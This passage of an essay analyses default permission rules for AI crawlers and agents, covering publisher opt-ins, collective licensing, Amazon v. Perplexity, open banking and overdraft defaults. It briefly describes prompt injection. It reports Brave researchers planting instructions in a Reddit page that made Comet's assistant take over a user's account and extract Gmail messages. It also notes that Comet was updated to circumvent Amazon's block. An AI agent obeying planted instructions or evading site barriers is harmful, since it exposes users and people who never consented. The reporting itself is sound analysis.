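Publishers now make similar arguments about AI. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group, told the Copyright Office that existing law is "opt in". When Cloudflare changed its rules for crawlers in July 2025, Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' association Digital Content Next, said, "Permission is the law when it comes to copyrighted content - full stop." His claim is too strong, at least in the United States, where fair use allows some use of copyrighted work without permission.

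Cloudflare (2025) relied more on economics. It said that AI crawlers, unlike search engines, send nobody back to the sites they copy, so creators lose both income and a reason to publish. AI companies would now need explicit permission to scrape sites on its network. Cloudflare called this blocking by default, but it also said it would ask every new customer whether to allow AI crawlers, which is prompted choice. In the same announcement, Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, said that most creators, unlike large sites, lack the resources to block crawlers or negotiate deals.

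In October 2025 Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out any copyright exception for text and data mining, with or without an opt-out, in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*. In July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said in *AI in Australia's interests* that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control of the price, and called anything less "theft".

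But "control" is a looser term than "permission", and a government could argue that a right to refuse provides it. The plan that leaked in October 2026 includes an exception with an opt-out. This would reverse Rowland's decision, but supporters could perhaps still claim that it gives artists control. Draft legislation was due in early 2027, according to *No free pass for AI* (2026), a summary the law firm Hamilton Locke wrote after the speech.

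The European Parliament's non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted in March by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, describes existing opt-out systems as "often impractical". For training, it proposes a better opt-out, possibly with an official list of refusals. For uses beyond training, such as a chatbot fetching a news article to answer a question, it would require express consent from rights holders, particularly news publishers.

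The argument about late refusals would suggest the reverse, since training is harder to undo than fetching. Parliament seems more concerned about chatbots competing with news sites. The European Commission replied in July with its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). It said that it was reviewing the copyright directive and completing a study of a registry of refusals, but it did not promise to change the default.

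France told Chin's court that any digital use of books required the owner's prior consent, and Germany objected that its own digital libraries had to license orphan works before using them. The EU departed from that position in 2019, when it adopted Article 4.

### Orphans, archives, blind readers and new search engines

Requiring permission does the most harm when nobody can give it. The family behind *Dust and Snow* could have answered a letter, but nobody can find the owners of many other books. Chin acknowledged that out-of-print books were falling apart in library stacks and that digitization would preserve them. An opt-in settlement would have protected the family's memoir but excluded books whose owners cannot be found. A rule that allowed use after a genuine search for the owner would suit books better, but a search takes too much effort for a single page from an old forum.

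Supporters of permission usually make exceptions for research and archives. The European Parliament asked the Commission to ensure that scientific research and the work of cultural heritage institutions are not restricted. The Copyright Office thinks noncommercial research is likely to be fair use if it does not allow portions of the works to reappear in a model's output. But a legal exception doesn't get an archive's crawler past a technical block. Hazaël-Massieux observed that sites trying to prevent AI training also ban crawlers that collect pages for other purposes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) quotes MIT researcher Shayne Longpre, who warned that such barriers already make the web harder for ordinary people to use, with more logins and tests to prove they are human.

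Blind readers had much to gain from the Google Books settlement. The National Federation of the Blind supported it, and Chin agreed that digitization would make it easier to convert books to Braille and audio. Some of this copying did not need the owner's permission, though, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that copying books to make them accessible to people with print disabilities was fair use.

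A blind customer might use an AI agent to read a lamp shop's page aloud. If every automated visitor had to wait for permission, the shop would lose a sale without knowing it. An exception for accessibility tools would help only if the site could tell them apart from other programs.

Under an opt-in default, a new search engine would depend on permissions that few site owners had written. Suppose a million owners would like to appear in search results, but only 1% have given permission to search engines in general. The new engine could list only 10,000 sites. If many of the other owners had given Google permission by name, the new engine could not catch up.

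The arguments for requiring permission are weak for search. A search engine can remove a page, most site owners know that search engines exist, and being found usually helps them. Cloudflare, which argues for permission, still lets search crawlers in by default. A closed default therefore makes the most sense for training, and perhaps for chatbot answers that replace visits, but much less sense as a rule for every program that reads a page.

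### Licenses that cover silent owners

Developers who need permission could buy it from companies with large collections. Getty Images told the Copyright Office that licenses for large quantities of training material were readily available. Meta replied that such deals would cover only a tiny fraction of the data its models need. The Office found that voluntary licensing can work for valuable material that owners can license in bulk, such as popular music and stock photographs, but that it was not proven to work for all training.

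Individual creators can join a collecting society, which licenses many people's works together and shares out the fees. Copyright Agency, an Australian collecting society, has let businesses use licensed news articles in prompts for workplace AI tools since May 2025, according to its *Collective licensing for AI*. It planned to add other content that its members had authorized. The arrangement is opt-in, so a developer still has no license from anyone who hasn't joined.

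Under extended collective licensing, a law authorizes a collecting society to license a whole category of works, such as published books, including works by people who never joined. Those people can claim a share of the fees, or opt out to refuse or negotiate for themselves. The EU's 2019 directive lets member states adopt such schemes for well-defined uses where asking each owner would be impractical. AIIA (2025), an Australian technology industry association, listed extended licensing among the options in its government's consultation, along with a compulsory license with no opt-out. Parliament's resolution suggests a similar presumption for news, under which a society would represent rights holders unless they chose to license individually.

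| Arrangement | Can a developer use a silent owner's work? | Is money due to the silent owner? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective license | No | No | Yes, by not joining |
| Extended collective license | Yes | Yes, if the society can find them | Yes, by opting out |
| Compulsory license | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Article 4 exception | Yes | No | Yes, by reserving rights |

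Extended licensing is an opt-out rule for owners who say nothing. The Copyright Office suggests it for sectors where voluntary licensing fails, but finds on the same page that requiring owners to opt out is inconsistent with consent. The Association of American Publishers has been more consistent, objecting that extended licensing also overrides owners' exclusive rights.

The scheme resembles the Google Books settlement, with a society in place of the Registry. It would answer several of Chin's objections, because a legislature would create it and any developer could buy a license, not just Google. But it would still treat silence as a license, which he also objected to. A society might have more reason than Google to look for missing owners, though that reason is weaker if the society can keep or redistribute unclaimed fees.

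Some groups that reject ordinary opt-outs would accept one that comes with payment. The Authors Guild proposes extended licensing to pay for past training, which would cover authors who never agreed to it but let those who opt out keep their right to sue. The Guild argues that payment is the realistic remedy because developers cannot yet remove whole works from trained models at scale. Since AI companies will also accept an arrangement that covers people who never agreed to it, much of their disagreement with these groups seems to be about payment and bargaining power.

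Under the Guild's proposal for future training, existing organizations would represent professional creators, and extended licensing would cover works that people don't usually sell. An organization would negotiate for the photographer who took the lamp seller's pictures. The extended license would probably cover the seller's own product descriptions, unless the seller heard about it and opted out.

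## The case that the user's permission is enough

People who defend user-directed agents think the user can give all the permission an agent needs. Suppose a customer sends an agent to buy a lamp. The customer already has an account with the shop, is about to pay it, and isn't copying anyone's work, so needs no licence from a collecting society. Defenders see the agent as the customer's tool, much like a browser, so they think a site's default for automated visitors shouldn't bind it. If the customer may read the page and place the order, they argue, the shop shouldn't control which software the customer uses to do so.

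Browser engineers have long thought this way, and their technical name for a browser is "user agent". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former employee of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, defends the idea. Websites would like browsers to show pages as designed, ads included, but visitors block the ads, translate the text or have a screen reader read it aloud, and nobody expects them to ask first. An agent can go further, skipping the site's layout and bringing back only what the person wanted.

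Platforms see an agent as another company entering their systems. Amazon has compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. On this view, customers can share their own passwords but can't let another company into Amazon's computers. The two sides disagree about whether an agent is more like a phone that a gym member may bring along or a friend who may not use the member's card.

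The disagreement matters most when a site has objected to agents. If the lamp shop has never mentioned them, hardly anyone would blame a customer for sending one. Showing that the customer may still send one after the shop has refused takes a stronger argument, which US judges had to consider in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

### What Amazon complained about

Perplexity, an AI search company, began shopping on Amazon for its subscribers in 2024, using a few Amazon accounts that it managed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) says that Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had agreed on terms. In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop through the customer's own account.

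Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily distinguish the assistant from a person. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). After complaining to Perplexity, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

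Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. The complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), called Perplexity an intruder that used "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon gave three main reasons for wanting to control agents: Perplexity's Comet browser might not choose the best price or delivery option, criminals could hijack the assistant and steal customers' data, and, before billing advertisers, Amazon had to filter out ads that only an agent had seen. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025) noted that Amazon's advertising had brought in $17.7 billion in the previous quarter. Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a competitor to protect that income.

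Amazon's argument that Comet makes shopping worse is weak, because someone who installs Comet has chosen to do without Amazon's recommendations. Its concern about advertising is real, but gives customers no reason to want Amazon in control. Security is the most serious of the three reasons, since people plant text on web pages that an AI model may follow as if it came from its user, which is called prompt injection. But as Educated Guesswork points out, flaws in ordinary browsers can do similar damage, and it isn't clear why prompt injection alone should prompt a lawsuit.

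The same author defends the borrowed user-agent string. Some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognize, so smaller browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave also identify themselves as Chrome much of the time. That is a reason for a new browser to use Chrome's string, but it doesn't justify an update meant to defeat a barrier Amazon had put up the day before.

### The order of March 2026

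On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order until the case is decided, against Perplexity. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) quotes her finding that the Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and to destroy the customer data they had collected there. The agents could still use the public pages.

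Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a website that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and used them to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power got around the block.

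The judges in Facebook v. Power Ventures accepted that users had arguably given Power permission at first, but held that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. The opinion compares this to borrowing jewelry from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can lend you the key, but if you arrive at the bank with a shotgun, the bank can throw you out and ban you. You need the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's to be in the building.

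*Power Ventures* therefore amounts to an open default for tools that users have authorized, because the user's permission is enough until the platform objects. It supports a customer who sends an agent to a lamp shop that hasn't objected, but not one who sends it to Amazon, which has.

No court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney thought the question was close, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). By early April a court had stayed the injunction, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported, and Perplexity had told the appeals court that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser.

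### Who entered the store?

The appeal turned on how Comet works. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, describes a browser and an assistant on the customer's computer and an AI model on Perplexity's servers. When a customer asks for a lamp, roughly the following happens:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon. If the customer has logged in, it also sends a cookie, a string of characters by which Amazon recognizes the customer.
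2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The model there chooses the next step, such as clicking "Add to cart", and sends it back.
4. The browser performs the click, and Amazon receives it from the customer's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this sequence, and according to EFF, the customer's password never leaves their device. Page contents do leave the device, and Chesney found that the agent sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

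At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung said the case depended largely on finding the right analogy, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested one possibility was that the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping stops if you cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer can't be the only one accessing the store.

Educated Guesswork replied that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's own machine. The shopping would then work without a connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would probably be just as unhappy. But the location of the computers is a weak argument for Perplexity too. Some scraping companies route their traffic through ordinary people's home connections, and most engineers would say that the scraping company is the visitor, whichever machine sends the request. Perplexity can also update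 Comet remotely and decides which model gives the instructions.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They took access to mean entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's. They concluded that the user had accessed the store with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. The California claim was likely to fail too, because that law defines access more broadly but still depends on which person did it.

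The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favor of the accused, because the CFAA carries criminal as well as civil penalties. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, customers who asked it to shop might be helping to commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

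The judges held that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's store and therefore needed no permission from anyone under this law. They did not hold that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal, so the ruling is a narrower victory for the user's side than it looks. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because its analysis was mostly about authorization, not access. A company that does enter a platform's computers after being refused permission still can't rely on its users' consent.

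Two other cases show the limits of this rule. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit thought that access "without authorization" doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open. The members whose profiles hiQ copied had given it no permission, and it didn't need any under the CFAA. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a federal trial court in California declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer.

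| Case | Was there a login? | Whose computer contacted the platform? | Did the CFAA prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Yes | The company's | Yes, once Facebook had withdrawn permission |
| *hiQ* (2022) | No | The company's | Probably not |
| *BrandTotal* (2022) | Yes | The user's | No, as far as the extension was concerned |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Yes, for accounts | The user's | Probably not |

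EFF wanted the court to follow *hiQ*, since anyone can see most of Amazon's product pages without logging in. That argument would protect an agent while it compares prices, but not while it checks out.

### What the ruling leaves open

The most obvious alternative for Amazon is contract law. In a footnote, the judges said their decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. LinkedIn succeeded with this approach against hiQ. After hiQ's success on the CFAA, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as the law firm Ropes & Gray describes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

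Amazon's terms bind its customers, however, so to enforce them Amazon might have to close the accounts of people who use Comet or even sue them. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees no easy answer. If terms of service can forbid agents, people could get into legal trouble for not checking the rules of every site they visit, but if they can't, a clearly stated refusal has no legal backing. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy up concert tickets, which suggests that a toolmaker can still be liable for what its customers do.

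The judges also expressly left tort claims undecided. Amazon could sue for trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's equipment, and Wilson Sonsini mentions the federal ban on circumventing copyright protections. The outcome could also differ for other kinds of agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a developer might count as the one accessing a website if its own servers contact the site or its agent has more autonomy.

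This makes the ruling a poor general guide to when a user's permission is enough. Suppose two customers ask their agents to buy the same lamp. One agent runs in a browser on the customer's laptop and the other in a browser on its developer's servers. The customers have given identical permission and may not know where their software runs, yet only the first agent's developer can rely on the August decision. Perplexity's abandoned scheme of ordering through its own Amazon accounts would probably fail the test as well. An anti-hacking law can reasonably depend on whose machine connected to the site, but that is little evidence of what the customer agreed to.

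The ruling also does not require any site to let agents in. A website can block agents it recognizes, as Cloudflare's new defaults do on pages with ads. Robots.txt helps less, partly because developers disagree about whether it applies to a program that a user has sent.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. By 21 September, Amazon had blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon now says that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August decision depended on what those servers do, so if the accusation is true and concerns that point, the decision could lose much of its force against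 Amazon.

### When the law lets customers open the door

Banks had this argument earlier with budgeting apps, which used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in as the customer and copy the figures off the screen. The banks objected for most of the reasons Amazon gives. The EU's second payment services directive, adopted in 2015, requires a bank to let a licensed company read a customer's payment account, or start a payment from it, if the customer explicitly consents. The bank can't insist on its own contract with the company, and may refuse access only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. In Britain, the competition authority also ordered the nine largest banks to build a common technical interface for such companies.

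Under open banking, the customer's permission is therefore enough only for companies that are authorized by a regulator and identify themselves to the bank. Comet's defenders find it hard to accept an identification duty for shopping agents, because a shop that can identify an agent can also block it. In banking, an app can safely identify itself because the law limits the bank's power to refuse it. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves while keeping the right to refuse them, and Perplexity has in effect claimed access without identification.

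American law began from a similar idea. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the act defines a consumer to include an agent acting on the person's behalf. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement this right. Banks would have to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorized. Those companies could collect only what they reasonably needed for the service the customer wanted, and would have to renew the customer's permission every year.

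Banks sued immediately. In 2025 the Bureau, under new leadership, told the court that its rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it and asked the public whether banks should be able to charge for access to customers' data. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered. JPMorgan Chase had already told the companies that connect apps to bank accounts that it would start charging them, and by November it had reached agreements with the firms responsible for most of the requests.

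Banks argue that they pay for secure systems that other businesses profit from. App companies reply that the data belongs to the customer and that fees let a bank tax its competitors. A fee can have much the same effect as refusing access. Suppose a budgeting app checks each account four times a day and the bank charges one cent per check, or $14.60 a year for each account. An app that earns $10 a year per customer would have to drop the service, even though every customer had given permission.

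The open banking model would be hard to apply to all online shops. Regulators can supervise a limited number of banks and payment firms, but they won't license every agent and make every shop build an interface for agents. Customers also have a stronger case for a legal right of access to a bank account, which holds their own money and financial history, than to a shop, since they could buy elsewhere.

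In an early case, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled the other way in 2016 against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken information about users of the microblogging service Weibo. It held that when an outside company collects such data through a platform's official interface, the user must agree to the platform's sharing the data, the platform must agree to the company's access, and the user must then agree to the company's use of it. This resembles the two permissions in the *Power Ventures* bank analogy, except that under the Chinese rule the platform's silence isn't enough.

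### People who agreed to nothing

In the Maimai case, the app compared phone contacts that its users had uploaded with Weibo's records, and so displayed information about people who had never used Maimai or agreed to this. Any rule based on the user's permission has this problem, because accounts contain other people's information. An Amazon account may hold the addresses of relatives who have received presents, and an email account consists largely of messages other people wrote.

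Suppose the customer asks an agent to check their email for the lamp's delivery date. The inbox also shows a message from the customer's sister about her medical tests. If the agent works like Comet, it may send the developer's servers a screenshot that includes part of that message. The customer had permission to read it, but the sister never agreed to show it to an AI company.

One argument that the user's permission is enough is that people have always shown letters to others. An executive's secretary reads the mail, and nobody thinks the correspondents must consent. This is a good argument for letting an agent look through an inbox to do a task. But a secretary sees one employer's letters, while an agent's developer may receive messages from millions of inboxes, and the people who wrote them have no practical way to refuse. If someone writes to 50 people and each has an independent 10%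 chance of using such an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. Even at 2% each, it is about 64%.

When a user gives an AI agent permission, an attack on the agent can also harm other people. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival to Perplexity's Comet browser, planted instructions in a Reddit page. When a user asked Comet's assistant to summarize the page, the attack took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from Gmail. The people who had written those emails had not agreed to the risk the user took.

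Facebook's history gives platforms a strong argument for deciding which companies their users can let in. Facebook used to let users give apps access to information about their friends. In 2018 it estimated that a personality quiz installed by about 300,000 people had obtained data on as many as 87 million people. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook later paid a $5 billion penalty to the US Federal Trade Commission, partly for letting apps collect data about users' friends. Platforms have good reason to avoid such penalties, but they can also use their customers' privacy as an excuse for keeping out competitors. The complaint against Perplexity raises both security and advertising revenue.

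A platform veto would also stop some people who have good reasons to use other people's accounts with the owners' consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that depend on volunteers' accounts. If the platform's agreement were required, a platform could block research into its own conduct.

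Europe's data protection rules deal with the problem by limiting what the company may do with the information. People may handle other people's data for purely personal purposes, but the companies that provide the tools for this remain subject to the law. The EU's data protection authorities considered the same question for open banking, where a customer's account shows whom they have paid. Their 2020 guidelines call these people "silent parties" and accept that an app may process their data to provide the service its customer requested, but generally not for other purposes.

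This would let the agent search the inbox for the delivery date without asking everyone who has ever written to the customer. But the developer could not keep the sister's message to train a model, even if the customer had ticked a box allowing it. The lamp shop could similarly object to the reuse of its pages. A customer may read the product description and place an order but has no right to license the photographs to an AI company, so the user's permission can justify reading and buying but not training.

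## The case that defaults are the wrong tool

An agent's developer can ask for access to a customer's email just when the customer wants to know when a delivery will arrive, and if the customer says no, it can ask again the next day. Some critics of defaults think the ability to choose when and how often to ask matters more than the default itself. In their view, a default holds when nobody with influence cares much which option people end up with, and a well-funded company that deals directly with its customers can usually move them off a default if it wants to.

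These sceptics rely most on evidence from American bank accounts. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis found that banks had persuaded many customers to give up a closed default that regulators had designed to last.

### The overdraft rule

Suppose a customer with $5 in the bank buys $25 worth of groceries with a debit card. The bank can decline the card, or it can pay the shop and charge a fee for lending the missing $20. In 2006 the median overdraft on a debit card was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid within a week, the fee amounted to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. Most people never overdrew. The 14% who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of the fees, and they were disproportionately poor.

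Until 2010, US banks could enroll customers in overdraft coverage automatically. The Federal Reserve then reversed the default, barring banks from charging for overdrafts at cash machines or on one-off card purchases unless the customer had opted in. The rule did not cover checks or regular payments such as rent. The Federal Reserve expected banks to try to get around the rule, so it required customers to take a definite step to sign up, such as ticking a box. Banks also had to describe the fees in a separate notice, give the same account terms to people who declined, and tell those who signed up that they could change their minds. Regulators hoped that most people would keep the default, as employees tend to do when a pension plan enrolls them automatically.

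Within months, one large bank reported that 53% of customers who used to overdraw at least ten times a year had signed up for overdraft coverage, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that at a group of large banks 45% of the heaviest users had signed up by the end of 2010, but only 15% of all account holders. Community banks that offered coverage reported sign-ups on 60% of accounts. The average fee rose to between $30 and $35, and by one estimate the banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

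### How the banks did it

People keep defaults for several reasons, and Willis shows that banks found an answer to each of them:

| Why people usually keep a default | What banks did |
|---|---|
| Leaving takes effort | Sent stamped cards with a box to tick, and let customers agree at a cash machine |
| Staying takes no effort | Made new and online customers choose yes or no before they could continue, and kept contacting people who hadn't agreed |
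| People put off decisions | Presented the date when the rule took effect as a deadline |
| People dislike losing what they have | Asked customers to sign up before the rule took effect, so that agreeing meant keeping their account as it was |
| People care more about the present than the future | Called signing up free, since the fees came later |
| People take a default as advice | Said that most customers preferred the service, and obscured which option was the default |

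In one survey, almost half of the people who had signed up for overdraft coverage said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, but no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey of people who had recently paid an overdraft fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal, more than half didn't believe they had ever agreed to the coverage. Some of these figures come from groups that campaign against overdraft fees, but bank employees also described pressure to sell the coverage by deceptive means.

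A customer who overdraws every month can bring a bank hundreds of dollars a year in fees. Banks therefore concentrated on signing up frequent overdrafters for overdraft coverage, though these were the people regulators had most wanted to protect. Banks phoned these customers at home and approached them in branches, and at least one bank paid staff a bonus for signing them up.

Willis points out that none of this proves those customers were worse off, since people can make a good decision for a bad reason. Other evidence suggests that many were. More than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card declined than pay a $35 fee. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) cites British trials in which automatic text alerts cut overdraft charges by 21% to 25%, so people would probably have avoided a fair number of overdrafts if they had noticed.

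According to Willis, a default is likely to fail when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm can reach people as they decide, the choice is confusing, and people have no settled preference. Credit cards show how much the firm's motive matters. A similar rule stopped card issuers from charging customers a fee for exceeding their credit limit unless they had agreed to it. But other rules effectively capped those fees at $35 a month, and most issuers decided it wasn't worth trying to get customers to agree.

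### Too sticky or too slippery

Willis (2014), in *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, applied the argument against defaults to companies that track people online. She argued that if tracking is allowed until people refuse, the default will be too sticky, because companies will make refusing tedious and many people who dislike being tracked will never do so. If tracking is barred until people agree, the default will be too slippery, because companies will persuade many to agree who would have refused if they had understood.

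Both failures had happened before. American banks may share certain information about their customers with other companies unless the customers refuse. Customers generally dislike this, but an early count found that only about 0.5% had refused. One institution warned customers that if they refused, "We may have to transfer your phone calls more often." The overdraft rule failed in the opposite way, because people were easily moved off its default. The same happened with a Dutch rule requiring consent to tracking. Most websites shut out visitors who didn't consent, and more than 90% of visitors agreed.

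Willis also doubts that either default would teach people much. The idea behind Ayres and Gertner's penalty defaults is that a company that dislikes a default has to explain it to persuade people to switch. But it is often easier for the company to rearrange the choice, for example by showing the "agree" button so often that people press it without thinking.

A default that fails in this way may be worse than having none. Once people have clicked, others can blame them for what follows, and politicians can say that they had a choice. Several US courts have upheld contract terms that keep customers from suing, partly because the customers could have opted out and didn't.

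The national Do Not Call list in the United States is an exception. Telemarketers may call people who haven't put their number on the list. They hate the list, but it works. Willis credits this to the Federal Trade Commission, a government agency, which runs the sign-up process itself. Telemarketers also need written consent to call anyone on the list, so they can't easily talk people out of it. This suggests that an opt-out can work even when companies strongly oppose it, if they don't control the sign-up process.

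### Leaving a default blindly

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar add that confusion alone can lead people to leave a default. They distinguish the effort of leaving, which may be a single click, from the effort of finding out whether leaving is a good idea. Economists usually assume that both keep people where they are. But someone who finds it too hard to learn whether leaving is a good idea still has to decide, and may leave on a guess. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this uninformed opt-out, a term that covers leaving any default, including a closed one.

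Their numerical example works well for AI agents. Suppose a mail service keeps agents out of every inbox until the account holder lets them in, and an agent's vendor asks users to allow access. Access would do $10 of harm to each of 60% of users, perhaps by exposing private messages, and would be worth $20 to each of the other 40%. Switching it on takes $1 of effort. Users know these odds but not which group they are in.

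On average, access is worth 0.4 × $20 − 0.6 × $10 = $2. Users who know only the odds should therefore switch it on, for an expected gain of $1 after the $1 effort of switching. All of them do, and 60% end up $11 worse off. If users could find out which group they belong to, only the 40% who benefit would switch, and the average gain would be 0.4 × $19 = $7.60. Finding out is therefore worth $6.60 to each user. If it takes an evening with the vendor's privacy terms, and users value that evening at more than $6.60, they are better off switching without finding out. Everyone then leaves the closed default because finding out takes too much effort.

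Here the guess is at least reasonable, because users gain on average. But suppose access does $20 of harm to the 60%, and the vendor's message leads users to think the harm is $10. All users still switch, although access now leaves them $4 worse off on average, or $5 including the effort of switching. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think something like this happened with overdrafts, as many customers signed up mistakenly believing that the coverage was a good deal.

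The vendor in this example would meet all four of Willis's conditions. It earns more if people connect their inboxes, and it is already talking to them. The request may combine reading, sending and storing messages, and few users will have thought about any of this. The vendor could wait to ask until the agent has found the customer's lamp order and needs only the delivery email to finish. The screen might offer two buttons, "Connect" and "Not now", and a customer who chooses "Not now" would see it again with the next parcel. The vendor could do all of this without lying. The mail service could help by running the permission screen itself, as the Federal Trade Commission runs its list, though a mail service that sells its own agent might not be impartial.

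Website owners are harder to reach. The operator of a training crawler usually has no dealings with the people whose pages it collects, and an old forum's administrator may have stopped reading email years ago. A closed default would probably stay in place there, unless the crawler's operator could persuade the company that hosts the forum to change the setting for all its customers. Large publishers are easy to contact, but they have lawyers and know what they want. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for agents that enter people's accounts than for crawlers that read public pages.

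### Rules that people can't click away

One response is to regulate how companies ask. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would ban tricks that make it harder to keep a default, such as a screen with no way to say a final "no", and leave misleading claims to false advertising law. Willis mentions a US rule that lets tax preparers ask customers only once for permission to use their tax information for marketing. A similar rule for agents would at least end the daily requests. But Willis thinks making an unpopular default hold would take many such rules, and American free speech law would block some of them. If that many rules are needed, regulators might as well regulate the conduct itself.

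For the mail service, that could mean duties that apply whatever the user has agreed to. The agent might have to read only the messages it needs for the task, and the developer might have to delete them afterwards. The European guidelines on "silent parties" in bank records are similar, because a customer's consent generally doesn't let an app reuse information about other people. Such duties would protect the customer's sister, who never saw the permission screen.

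Duties can also make people more likely to keep a default, as the fee cap did for credit cards. But Willis notes that once the law has made opting out safer, more people would benefit from it, while companies have less reason to invite them to do it. Some people who would be better off opting out will therefore keep the default.

Under a compulsory license, developers may use a work but must pay for it. An owner's silence then matters less, because developers owe the money either way. But the price is hard to set. In the earlier example of 1,000 websites, crawlers cost 300 owners $50 each, or $15,000 in total. Paying every site $15 would also total $15,000, but the 300 owners would still lose $35 each. Paying every site $50 would cover all the losses, but it would cost developers $50,000, most of which would go to sites that gain from crawlers.

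Another option is to make developers pay for the harm their agents do. Developers know their systems' weaknesses better than users do and can fix them more easily. When Brave's researchers used a Reddit page to take over a Comet user's account, the user could have done little about the flaw.

But liability is often a default too. Willis notes that almost all US states let shareholders collect damages from careless directors unless the company's articles say otherwise, and that 99 of the 100 largest companies had removed this right. A developer could put a similar waiver in its terms of service, so the law would have to ban such waivers. Even then, liability would do little about small or untraceable harms, such as a news site's lost visits or one page's contribution to a language model.

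Sceptics could also propose requiring agents and crawlers to identify themselves. This would do little alone, but a website can't bill or sue a visitor it can't identify. Comet's defenders would object, as they do now, that a shop can more easily block an agent it recognizes.

### Why these duties still need a default

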